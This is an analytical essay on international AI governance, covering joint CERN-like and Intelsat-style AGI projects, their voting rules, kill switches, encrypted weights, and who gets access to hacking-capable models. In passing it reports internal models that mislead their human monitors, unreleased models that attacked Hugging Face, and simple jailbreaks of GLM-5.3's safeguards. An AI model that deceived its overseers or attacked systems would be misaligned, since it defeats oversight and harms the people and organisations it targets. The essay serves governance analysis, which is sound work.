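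The labs' revenue and fundraising give a better idea of the gap. Anthropic was close to breaking even in the spring of 2026, so it was probably spending about what it earned, nearly $47 billion a year. That is about seven times the cost of the 2026 run and cluster together. Much of that spending goes to serving customers, which a research laboratory would do less of. But Anthropic's share sales in November raised roughly three times CFG's three-year budget.

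The blueprint therefore proposes betting on new methods and on industries that care more about reliability and control than about having the very best model, rather than trying to match the leaders' spending. Its examples are the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral, which show that a lab can stay fairly close to the frontier for much less money, though neither has shown that it can lead. A partnership that achieved the same would mainly protect against losing access to foreign AI, which may be worth a few hundred million dollars a year to many governments.

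### Would another lab make the race worse?

A public developer would be another competitor, which raises the risk of catastrophe in Gan's model. A latecomer far behind the leaders would probably put less pressure on them than an equal would. But a bridge-power laboratory would start behind, and lagging players took more risks in the AI race experiment.

Abecassis and colleagues reply that their partnership would not have to chase profit or market share. They also hope that its caution would attract researchers, so other labs would have to become more careful to keep their staff. This could work if the members accepted being behind. However, the blueprint also promises them stronger armed forces and a chance to match or surpass the frontier, and governments that have paid billions for that will be impatient.

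Brundage's plan largely avoids this objection if the existing labs join, because there would be fewer competitors. A safety laboratory avoids it too, except where its discoveries also make models more capable.

### Slow committees and rising costs

CERN itself moves slowly. Its first members took more than two and a half years to turn their initial agreement into a treaty in force. In May 2026, after several years of consultation, the Council asked CERN's management to prepare a decision on a new accelerator, which it hopes to make by 2028, according to Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026). Particle physics can tolerate such delays, but AI costs are rising quickly. If the blueprint's growth rates hold, in two years the largest AI cluster would be 3.6 times as expensive and the largest training run almost six times as expensive.

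CFG would avoid the delay of a new treaty by making the laboratory a Joint Undertaking, a form of partnership that EU law already provides for. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, is a Joint Undertaking and started work ten months after the Commission proposed it. But EU auditors found that it had struggled to recruit specialists and had only 36 staff in 2023. CFG blames some of EuroHPC's problems on unclear responsibilities and self-imposed hiring restrictions, and wants the new laboratory to be free to pay competitive salaries.

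An EU envoy warned on November 30, 2026, that Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). Up to seven of those months will have passed by the time the new European laboratory opens.

The Tony Blair Institute considers complete self-sufficiency in AI too expensive and too slow for most countries. Pooling partly addresses this, because no member has to do everything alone. Abecassis and colleagues add that the investment would be worthwhile even if the partnership never reached the frontier, since members would keep the data centres, the data and the trained staff. This is a fair defence of the infrastructure, but not of a frontier training programme, which loses most of its value if the resulting model is no better than a free one.

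### Does the idea distract from inspections?

Some advocates of international AI rules consider a CERN for AI a distraction. They argue that the version governments might fund, a laboratory trying to catch up, would do little for safety. They think merging all the frontier labs and pausing development would do much more, but they don't expect the companies to agree. In their view, AI safety mostly lacks enforcement and political will, and more research won't supply either. They want governments to agree first on red lines that no AI project may cross, and then to create an agency modelled on the IAEA to check compliance.

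The argument is convincing about the danger of losing control, because a laboratory in Europe has no power over a reckless one in California or Beijing. But European governments are paying for a laboratory mainly because they fear dependence on foreign AI, and inspectors can't give them a model of their own. If they cancelled the laboratory, most of the money would probably not go to inspections.

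*Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, by Brundage, argues that the crisis over Iran's nuclear programme shows why an inspection agency alone could not prevent international crises over AI. Hassabis has called for both a joint laboratory and an equivalent of the IAEA. The two could help each other, because inspectors need people who know how to train a frontier model. But a government that has just opened an expensive laboratory may feel that it has dealt with AI and neglect an agreement on inspections, which would affect the labs that are already ahead.

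## Who would control a joint project with a monopoly on AGI?

A joint laboratory that competes with private labs can't make them slow down. Governments could instead make one international project the only legal developer of AGI. The most detailed plan of this kind would give the United States 52 percent of the votes, so how well it would check American power depends on which decisions the other countries could block.

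### Why allow only one developer?

A lab without rivals doesn't lose customers by waiting. In Gan's model, a sole developer would be as willing to accept a month of delay as competing labs would be if they were all bound by a common rule.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in its proposal *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that the main advantage of a monopoly is time. The project could pause for a few months whenever safety work fell behind and put AI researchers to work on safety during the pause. It could also develop useful tools before dangerous ones.

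These advantages shrink if a strong rival stays outside. Forethought's earlier *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) warned that merging the Western labs might prompt China to merge its own. Pooling chips could lengthen the West's lead and give it more time to pause, but politicians who created the project to beat China might refuse to pause. The public would also lose some benefits of competition, because rival labs look for faults in each other's models and publish safety research to seem more responsible.

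Security is a weaker argument for a joint project than it first appears. One project has fewer systems to defend than five companies, and intelligence agencies could help protect it. But it would be a more valuable target, and a very large project would have more staff and buildings for spies to infiltrate. A government can also require strong security from several companies without merging them.

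### MAGIC, the strictest version

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a secure facility that would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of compute and have cloud companies block them. The suggested limit was $10^{24}$ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53.

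MAGIC's researchers would begin with models no more capable than existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If they succeeded, they would slowly increase the models' capabilities. Otherwise, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Nobody knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe, so this rule could amount to a ban on more capable models lasting many years. Work on narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans, could continue outside the facility.

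The first products would be scientific results, such as new medicines, which cost little to share with every member. Staff would work in separate groups on computers with no internet connection, and could go to prison for leaks. They would perhaps work in a neutral country such as Singapore. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that putting all safety research in one place could slow it down, and suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories as a compromise.

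The proposal doesn't cover whether governments would accept the ban or how members would vote. The lack of voting rules is a serious gap because outsiders would find it very hard to supervise a secret facility when no competitor could check its claims.

### The satellite precedent

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a useful precedent because its members agreed on voting rules. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States invited allies to join even though it could have built the network alone. The United States wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and a network that also served poorer countries. The members signed interim agreements in 1964, two years after Congress passed the founding law, and the satellites covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

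The interim agreements gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5 percent. For fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed a further 12.5 percent from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so at least some European countries had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, a further 8.5 percent was enough for some of these decisions, including budgets and launches. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

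The parties reached a quick deal by promising to renegotiate it later. From 1973, the permanent agreements capped the American vote at 40 percent, and the American company that had managed the network began to hand over its management. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competitors had taken much of its business.

AGI would be a harder case than Intelsat. Other countries had some leverage over Intelsat because a global network needed ground stations on their territory, but the United States could run AGI from its own data centres. AGI would also matter far more to the US armed forces than Intelsat did, since they used separate satellites for secret communications.

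### How "Intelsat for AGI" would work

Forethought's proposal has nine founding countries. Five are the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. They already have arrangements for sharing secrets. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because the chip industry depends on their companies. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, but Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later. Companies, individuals and other governments, including China's and Taiwan's, could buy shares.

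Members would promise not to train any model with more than $10^{27}$ FLOP without the project's permission. To get it, they would have to accept checks that the model wasn't learning to automate AI research. This makes the monopoly narrower than MAGIC's, because a member could still train a very large model for another purpose. According to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), limiting only the most dangerous abilities might also win over the AI industry, although doing so may not be technically possible. It would be difficult, since a model that is very good at programming already has much of the ability needed for AI research.

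The project would hire one or more existing labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models, but the project would own them. Half of its compute would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. For this proposal, Forethought counts a system as AGI only if it can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human experts. An expert committee would settle any dispute over whether the project had achieved AGI.

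A country that stayed out could remain "in good standing" by not attacking members or training such large models without permission. It would get cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, a share of the profits and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. Members would cut all other countries off from trade in AI and AI-made products. The whole arrangement depends on finding a way for inspectors to catch secret projects.

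### Who could outvote whom?

Voting power would depend on share ownership. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would split 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, half of it divided equally among them and half by population. Investors could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages.

An ordinary decision would need a simple majority. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The table assumes that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders have equal stakes.

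| Who votes together | Ordinary decision | Major decision |
|---|---|---|
| United States alone (52 percent) | Can pass or block it | Can only block it |
| United States and five other founders (about 61 percent) | Can pass it | Need about 5 percent more from other countries |
| All nine founders (67 percent) | Can pass it | Can just pass it |
| Any four founders without the United States (7.5 percent) | Cannot block it | Can block it |
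| Everyone except the United States (48 percent) | Cannot pass or block it | Can block it, but not pass it |

The smaller founders' power comes almost entirely from the rule that six founders must agree. Without that rule, four of them with 7.5 percent of the votes could block very little. China would have less power than these four, because it could not block anything alone even if it bought all 23 percent of the shares for sale.

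Major decisions include choosing the lab, deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting limits on the principles it follows, such as a ban on loyalty to any one country or person. Starting a training run does not count as a major decision, so the United States could order one alone if it followed a safety policy approved by two-thirds of the votes. It is also unclear whether using a model inside the project counts as deployment. This gap is dangerous because a model that helps to build its successor may never need to be released outside the project.

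**Shares without votes.** Companies and individuals could own shares but not vote, which could change the result. If $x$ percent of the shares carry no votes and drop out of the count, the American share of the vote is

$$\frac{52}{100-x}$$

This reaches two-thirds when $x$ is 22. If companies bought the whole 23 percent, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. It would have the same share of votes before anyone bought any of the 23 percent, which is probably when the project would choose its first contractor. The draft also doesn't clearly give votes to countries in good standing. Without their 10 percent, the United States would reach two-thirds once companies held only 12 percent.

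In the main proposal, five other founders would still have to agree to any major decision. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition and requires only two-thirds of the votes. Amending the treaty is also a major decision, so under the draft the United States might be able to rewrite the rules alone.

Counting the companies' shares as abstentions would cause the opposite problem, because supporters would need 66.7 of the 77 votes that anyone could cast, and opponents with just over 10 percent of all votes could block any major decision. It would be better to put the founders' condition into the treaty and set voting power separately from ownership.

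### What it would cost, and why anyone would join

Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and wants the project to fund runs three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Extending the growth rate in the bridge-power blueprint from 2028 to 2030 gives a cost of only about $38 billion for the largest run. A trillion dollars looks too high for one run, though it could be realistic for a project that also has to buy chips, build power stations and pay for several runs.

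Countries in good standing would get their 10 percent of the shares free, so the investors would have to cover the cost. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares but pay about 58 percent of the bill, or $578 billion of the first trillion. If the other eight founders split their part equally, each would pay about $21 billion, roughly 8 percent of New Zealand's yearly output. Their stakes would probably have to be unequal, so some of the smaller founders would have even fewer votes than in the table.

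A joint project would give the United States help with the cost, access to foreign researchers who might refuse to work on a purely American project, and first claim on the best chips. The United States would also keep control of most decisions. Its allies could pressure it by threatening to withhold chip-making machines, close their markets to American AI, or build a rival together, as European countries did when they founded Airbus to compete with Boeing. The alternative for the allies is that the United States builds AGI without them and gives them no say in what happens next.

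Some of these threats are hard to believe today. Forethought thinks they would become more credible if governments expected AI to improve explosively, because countries that feared losing all their power would take greater risks. But an American president who expected this might decide that 52 percent was not enough. The allies therefore need to bargain early, because a Dutch refusal to supply chipmaking machines would limit the production of new chips but wouldn't affect those already running in Texas.

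### Could the project become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) explains why the voting rules might matter far beyond the project. If alignment works, the project has to decide whom its AGI will obey when the AGI's written principles are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If the AGI then improves into superintelligence very quickly, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army and disarm every other country before anyone could stop it. Nobody could then force the board to hand power back, though it could choose to.

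This is speculative, because progress might be slow, competitors might catch up, or the need to build factories and run experiments might hold AI back. The argument is strongest for governments, because a state can usually take over a company that becomes too powerful. Forethought expects a government to do so if a private lab reaches AGI first, and prefers a project planned with allies to one that officials improvise in a crisis.

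If the first AGI project might end up ruling the world, it should belong to several democracies rather than one country. If one became authoritarian, the others could resist. Voting power should be fixed, because with one vote per person, a country could win control by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement should be temporary, so that people can design something better with AGI's help.

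Forethought argues that including every country would add little. Moving from one ruler to representing a hundred million people is a hundred-million-fold increase, while moving from hundreds of millions to all 8 billion is only about a tenfold increase. It also cites a survey in which 64 percent of people across 24 countries approved of rule by a strong leader or the military, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to take part.

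The arithmetic is less persuasive than it looks because the people a project represents don't necessarily control it. Under the proposed rules, the American government would make all the ordinary decisions, however many Germans and Koreans the project officially represented. People in India or Nigeria could also reasonably object that nine countries had judged them unready to vote on their own future. Forethought itself calls the choice of founders unjust to most of the world's population and defends it only on the grounds that it is feasible.

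The promise that the arrangement will be temporary is weaker than it was for Intelsat. The draft treaty requires permanent rules within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. In the 1960s, everyone expected the American lead in satellites to shrink, so the United States gave up votes it would probably have struggled to keep. After AGI, its lead in AI might be growing, and nobody could pass new rules without its consent.

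### Checks inside the project

Safety rules inside the project would make it harder for leaders to misuse their votes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes such rules for a project run by the US government alone, but a joint project could use most of them.

A board of civilian experts would have the legal power to stop development. The technical staff would have to present evidence that a model was safe before they started training it, after the first stage of training, before using it inside the project, and before giving it access to more systems. At each point, the project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Adding these checkpoints to Forethought's list of major decisions would make the list cover internal use.

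Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run, as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. The longer the halt, the more senior the person who would have to approve it, which limits sabotage by someone who only pretends to be worried. A separate team with no responsibility for the schedule would estimate the risk. Employees could dispute decisions anonymously through a representative.

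Hastings-Woodhouse expects these rules to cause pauses, because nobody can yet produce convincing evidence that a much more capable model is safe. A project without competitors could accept pauses more easily than a private lab. Its staff would also have nowhere else to build AGI, whereas OpenAI's board lost its fight with Altman in 2023 partly because the staff could leave for Microsoft.

These checks work better against carelessness than against a determined leader. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to prepare for an attempted coup by its own members, perhaps with emergency shutdowns or military intervention, but sets aside the wider problem of concentrated power. If the head of the host government led the coup, the soldiers sent to stop it would be under that leader's command. An international project has an advantage here because at least some of the people with the power to object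 live in other countries and don't work for that leader.

### Could the host country break the locks?

Forethought proposes two physical safeguards in case the United States seizes the data centres once AGI exists. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to kill switches. The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six founders agreed.

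A standard way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. The project encrypts the weights with a secret key $s$ and chooses a random curve that starts at $s$:

$$f(x) = s + a_1x + a_2x^2 + a_3x^3 + a_4x^4 + a_5x^5$$

Each founder receives a different point on the curve, from $f(1)$ to $f(9)$. Any six points are enough to work out the whole curve and find $f(0) = s$. Five points reveal nothing about the key, because a curve of this kind passes through them for every possible value of $s$. (Real systems use a finite set of numbers, but the principle is the same.)

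This protects stored weights very well. If American soldiers seized every encrypted copy, their government would still have only one of the six points it needed to decrypt them. But a model can't run while its weights are encrypted. Once six founders approve its use, the project has to load the decrypted weights onto chips, half of which are on American soil. Anyone who can extract the weights from those chips can then use the model without the other founders' approval.

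Protecting a model while it runs is much harder. *Shared model governance* means that a model runs only if all the parties agree, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists it as unsolved. One approach lets several parties compute with the weights without any of them seeing the complete set, but this adds a lot of computation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes another approach, which keeps a small but essential part of the model in a data centre that other countries monitor, so that every answer has to pass through it. The host might retrain the missing part, which would probably be much cheaper than training a whole model.

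The project could also encrypt the weights so that only certain chips could read them. According to the same report, this would probably fail against physical attacks unless engineers made the chips much tougher. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that even the best current systems rely on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights. It proposes replacing them with a single purpose-built device, but nobody has shown that such a device could survive months in a hostile government's laboratory.

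Kill switches have a similar weakness. If a switch works by receiving a stop command, the host can cut the cable. Bostrom's version is better because the data centres shut down unless foreign governments keep sending permission, so the host would have to alter the chips to keep them running. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) treats a government that openly tries to unlock chips in its possession as the most demanding threat. Such a government could edit the circuits with an ion beam, although most ion-beam tools are too imprecise for the tiny parts of advanced chips. The United States would have a further advantage because American companies design most of the chips.

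Making the switches too easy to use is also dangerous. Forethought doesn't settle whether one founder could shut everything down alone. If each of nine founders had a 1 percent chance per year of doing so by mistake, the project would have almost a 9 percent chance of a mistaken shutdown each year. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that shared control over training gives enormous power to everyone with a veto. Requiring several founders to act together would prevent most accidents, but a host would then need to win over or intimidate fewer of them to block a shutdown.

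Forethought doubts that the United States would accept foreign kill switches. A milder alternative is for each founder to own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. This would be easy to enforce for chips on the founder's own territory. But the United States would still have half of an exceptionally large supply, probably enough to run AGI.

Still, the locks may be useful even if the host can eventually break them. If the United States took six months to unlock the chips, its allies would have six months to stop supplying machines, shut down their own data centres and warn the American public. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that accept new rules only with signatures from several states, so that even the strongest state could not easily leave an agreement on its own. The delay would not help if the host could gain a decisive advantage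 during it with what it already has, which might be possible if superintelligence is close.

The allies would be safer if they had working models of their own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a US-led allied project might transfer complete model weights to licensed organisations in each member country. An ally with a full copy and enough chips could keep running the model after a break with Washington. However, thieves would have more places to steal the weights from.

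### One project or several?

In 2024, Forethought concluded that centralising Western AGI development would probably be a mistake, because it had seen no convincing way to stop a project from ignoring the checks on it once the project became powerful enough. Having several labs provides a check that is harder to abolish, since each has the expertise to notice if a rival is secretly training its AI to obey one person.

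But power could still be concentrated even with several labs. One of them might pull far ahead, and a few American chief executives may have more in common with each other than nine governments do. Forethought's 2024 judgement also rested partly on its authors' belief that the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI was below 10 percent. Someone who puts that chance at 50 percent would reasonably accept a greater risk of dictatorship in exchange for time to pause.

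A compromise would limit the project to the first stage of training and to safety tests. It would have to share models almost as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt them and sell access. Customers would have a choice of suppliers, and the project would have less direct influence over the economy. But it would still control the initial training of every model, and could keep the strongest one for itself.

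In January 2026, Forethought tentatively called an international project the most desirable feasible plan, while warning that the specifics were almost certainly wrong. The proposal's author has since become more hesitant, partly because he now thinks a sudden explosion in AI capabilities is less likely, and partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment. Both changes weaken the case for a monopoly. Forethought doesn't currently plan to continue the work.

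It has also published a less drastic proposal that needs no monopoly. Once AI reached agreed levels of capability, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. This would be much easier to accept than giving eight allies a say over American AI, but one month is very little time, given that the first Intelsat agreements took two years.

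## Who should get access to the strongest models?

Forethought proposes an AGI project that would offer outside countries cheap but restricted access to its AI. The offer's value depends on what those countries could do with a model and how easily the project could cut off their access. Every other public or private lab with a strong model also has to decide who may use it.

### Four forms of access

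Most people use frontier models through the developer's servers, and the weights stay there. This lets the developer watch for misuse, ban users, improve its safeguards or withdraw the model.

Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, for example on medical records or on text in a language the developer neglected. A developer can let customers do this on its own servers. The developer gives up some control, because fine-tuning can weaken a model's safeguards, but it can still inspect the training data and delete the resulting model.

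Guaranteed compute is a right to use a set number of chips in somebody else's data centre. The recipient can run any model whose weights it has or train a new one. The chips' owner may know little about what the recipient is using them for, and can't take back a model that the recipient has already copied elsewhere.

Downloadable weights give the receiver the most freedom. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model as they like and rely on a version that nobody can change or retire. But the developer can't monitor the copies, ban a criminal or recall the model if it turns out to be dangerous.

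| Form of access | What the receiver can do | What the giver still controls | Can the giver withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use through servers | Ask questions, build products | Safeguards, monitoring, who may use it | Yes, at once |
| Fine-tuning on servers | Adapt the model to its own needs | The same, plus the training data it accepts | Yes, including the adapted model |
| Guaranteed compute | Run or train any model it has | The chips | The chips, but not models already copied elsewhere |
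| Downloadable weights | Anything, including removing safeguards and passing on copies | Nothing, except future versions | No |

### Models that can hack

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find flaws in software and build complete attacks on its own. Anthropic gave access only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. Anthropic later made a version of Claude Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards. Only vetted organisations can use it, the journalists Baptista and Chen report. OpenAI also requires organisations to register to use its best hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

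The Chinese company Z.ai, also called Zhipu, held its model back for a much shorter time. When it announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, it delayed publishing the weights for two weeks to improve its safeguards and let selected security partners use the model first, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also promised to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users, but it acknowledged that once the weights were public, it couldn't control how people changed or used the model.

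Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic sells a competing model, so the comparison deserves some caution, but weak safeguards are a general problem with open weights. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers asked again a few times. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, puts the cost of removing GLM-5.3's safeguards at a few thousand dollars.

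GLM-5.3 is still weaker than the best closed models. By Z.ai's figures, it scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real flaws into attacks, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was Irregular's best result for any open model. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's abilities are similar to those of Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's restrictions gave defenders about five months.

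Other tests suggest a similar gap. AISI compared two slightly older open models with closed ones on 70 short hacking tasks and several simulated computer networks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The open models were 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Nobody defended the simulated networks, so the tests are better evidence of the gap between models than of how well the models would do against a bank. The tests also don't measure how far open models lag in biology.

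A lab can't preserve the gap by keeping its weights private if others publish theirs. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Another Chinese model, Kimi K3, then beat it on ExploitBench, and by mid-September CAISI considered GLM-5.3 the best open model for hacking. If any one of these companies had kept its weights private, open models would have reached the same level at most a few months later.

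### Do attackers or defenders gain more?

Defenders and attackers both need to find flaws in software. Z.ai says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, including some in the widely used Linux operating system. Open weights also help defenders whom a lab has not chosen to trust. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face wanted AI to help investigate, but the safeguards on American frontier models blocked its requests, so it used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead.

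Criminals benefit from open models too. In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Axios mentions an automated attack on Taiwan's government that also used open-source AI agents.

Whether wide access is worth the danger depends largely on how fast defenders can repair what they find. Suppose they fix half of the remaining flaws every $h$ months, and attackers get an equally good model $L$ months after the defenders do. The share of flaws still open at that point is

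$$2^{-L/h}$$

If half the remaining flaws were fixed every month, a five-month lead would reduce 10,000 flaws to about 300. If fixing half of them took five months, 5,000 would remain. A two-week lead would leave about 7,100 even at the faster rate. Z.ai's delay was therefore probably too short to make much difference to the world's software, though it may have given a few partners time to fix their most serious flaws.

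The calculation is optimistic in that an attacker may need only one flaw, and a hospital can take years to install a published fix. But a fix protects everyone who installs it, however many attackers there are. If a model is good at hacking, a lab could reasonably widen access through its own servers first, and publish the weights once defenders have had enough time with the model.

This reasoning doesn't carry over well to biological weapons. The human body has no equivalent of a software update, and vaccines take months to develop and produce even when the pathogen is known. If a model could substantially help a small group make a pandemic virus, extra months of preparation might still leave billions of people vulnerable. The case for keeping such a model's weights private is therefore much stronger, even if many researchers would make good use of them.

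Wide access also limits the power any one lab or government can gain from AI. If thousands of organisations have their own copies of a strong model, no company can switch off all the copies, and a government will find it harder to use AI against critics who have it too. But open models need to be close enough to the frontier to provide this check. A free model six months behind may be adequate while AI improves gradually, but a poor check if a lab can gain a decisive lead within those six months.

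### Should the best models stay inside the labs?

Many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe that the companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, bases this on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some want to reserve future frontier models for internal use, while others doubt that anyone should train new ones.

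Keeping a model inside a lab stops outsiders from misusing it, as long as nobody steals the weights, but it does little to stop the model from acting on its own. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The models that attacked Hugging Face were unreleased, and Mills reports that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or mislead their human monitors about it.

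It would also make the labs more powerful. Anthropic has already used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than 150 years. A lab that kept such a model to itself could use it to design medicines, find flaws in its rivals' software or build its next model. AISI compares open models with closed models that the public can already use, so open models are probably further behind the labs' best internal ones. This gives defenders more time to prepare, but it also makes open models a weaker check on the labs than the published gap suggests.

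Some insiders would have labs sell products for science, mathematics and business that rely on the strongest models, without giving customers access to the models themselves. People could then benefit from a new drug developed with a model without being able to use that model to design a virus. But the lab would decide which problems to use the model on, and it might delay work on diseases that mainly affect poor countries.

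If labs keep their best models internal, outside evaluators should at least be able to test them, for instance on the labs' premises, and examine records of how the labs use them. Someone outside the company would then have a chance to notice if the model is dangerous or the company is abusing it, even though the public would still have no access. Government evaluators would be the obvious choice, but those from most countries would need an invitation from the American or Chinese authorities.

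### Chinese models in American companies

American companies are already using Chinese models while American labs argue about who may use theirs. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, use them for jobs such as programming and customer support. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) reports that Airbnb's customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash have not paid the Chinese developers.

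The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese AI models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American phone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove it. AI models could be harder to trace than phone masts, since companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its Chinese models would take six months.

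The comparison is only partly convincing. Airbnb runs its models on servers in the United States, which greatly reduces the risk of sending customers' data to China. The developer also can't switch off a copy that a company has already downloaded. A model might still contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests don't reveal. That is a good reason to keep it out of power stations and government networks, but the concern is less urgent for a system that summarises complaints about holiday flats.

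Companies come to depend on future versions of the models they use. The committee notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company that lost access to updates would still have a working model, but it would fall further behind its competitors every month.

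Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) cites Chinese industry experts who said American curbs would raise costs for companies and consumers. Global Times is a state newspaper, but the committee concedes that American developers offer nothing comparable at the price. Its chairman and the chairman of the China committee want a national effort to build American models that companies can download. That would reduce dependence on China, but criminals could download the models too, including any as capable as GLM-5.3.

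### Plans for sharing access

The Frontier AI Collaborative, which Ho and colleagues outlined in 2023, would be a partnership of governments and companies that brings advanced AI to countries that might otherwise miss out. It could distribute existing models and perhaps develop new ones for needs that commercial labs neglect. Its precedents include Gavi, which helps poor countries buy vaccines, and the IAEA's nuclear fuel bank, a reserve of reactor fuel for countries whose normal supply fails. The fuel bank gives countries less reason to enrich uranium themselves, a process that can also produce material for bombs.

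The equivalent for AI would be to let countries use a strong model without giving them its weights. Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that access could also be a reward for joining an international safety agreement. This works only if the Collaborative can withdraw access from members that break the rules. But a member that depended on the model would then risk a sudden cut-off like the one Anthropic's foreign customers suffered in June 2026.

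The Collaborative could reduce this risk by running the model in several member countries and requiring most members to agree before it cut anyone off. It could also promise long notice before cutting off ordinary uses such as health care, while keeping the right to block dangerous requests immediately. Running the model at more sites raises the risk of theft, so the plan would suit models somewhat behind the frontier better than the best ones.

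Governments have promised much less so far. At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, they took note of a voluntary charter on spreading access to basic AI resources, but it doesn't oblige any lab to share a model.

A more radical plan would put all the most powerful AI chips in a limited number of internationally supervised computing centres, and a treaty would give every member the same right to use them. A 2023 study by The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers, credits the idea to the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. The network's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports its next survey, in which 42 percent of the 180 respondents thought the plan would be highly or very highly effective. It came fourth out of five governance models, though the most popular one got only 51 percent. Because the respondents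 had chosen to take part, these figures show only that the idea has some support among interested people.

Several respondents objected that companies would lose the profits that pay for AI development, governments would have to hand over their own capabilities, and the centres would be very attractive targets for hackers. They also objected that countries outside the treaty could build AGI alone. One respondent argued that anyone with a good gaming computer can develop AI. This is wrong for frontier models, though such a computer can run many weaker ones.

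### Would equal access be equal?

The survey question didn't define equal rights to the chips. Suppose 190 countries shared a million chips. If each country got the same number, Iceland would have one chip for about 74 people and India one for about 277,000. If the centres divided the chips by population, India would get roughly 178,000 and Iceland 48, which is too few to train a model near the frontier. A treaty could also let every country buy as much computing time as it wanted at the same price, but then the richest countries would use most of it.

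Open weights have a similar problem, because running them takes expensive hardware. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights. At one byte each, a single copy would fill the memory of four Nvidia H100 chips, leaving no room to process users' requests. Those chips would cost about $120,000, at the $30,000 per chip used earlier for the bridge powers. A university in a rich country can easily afford this, but many universities in poor countries can't.

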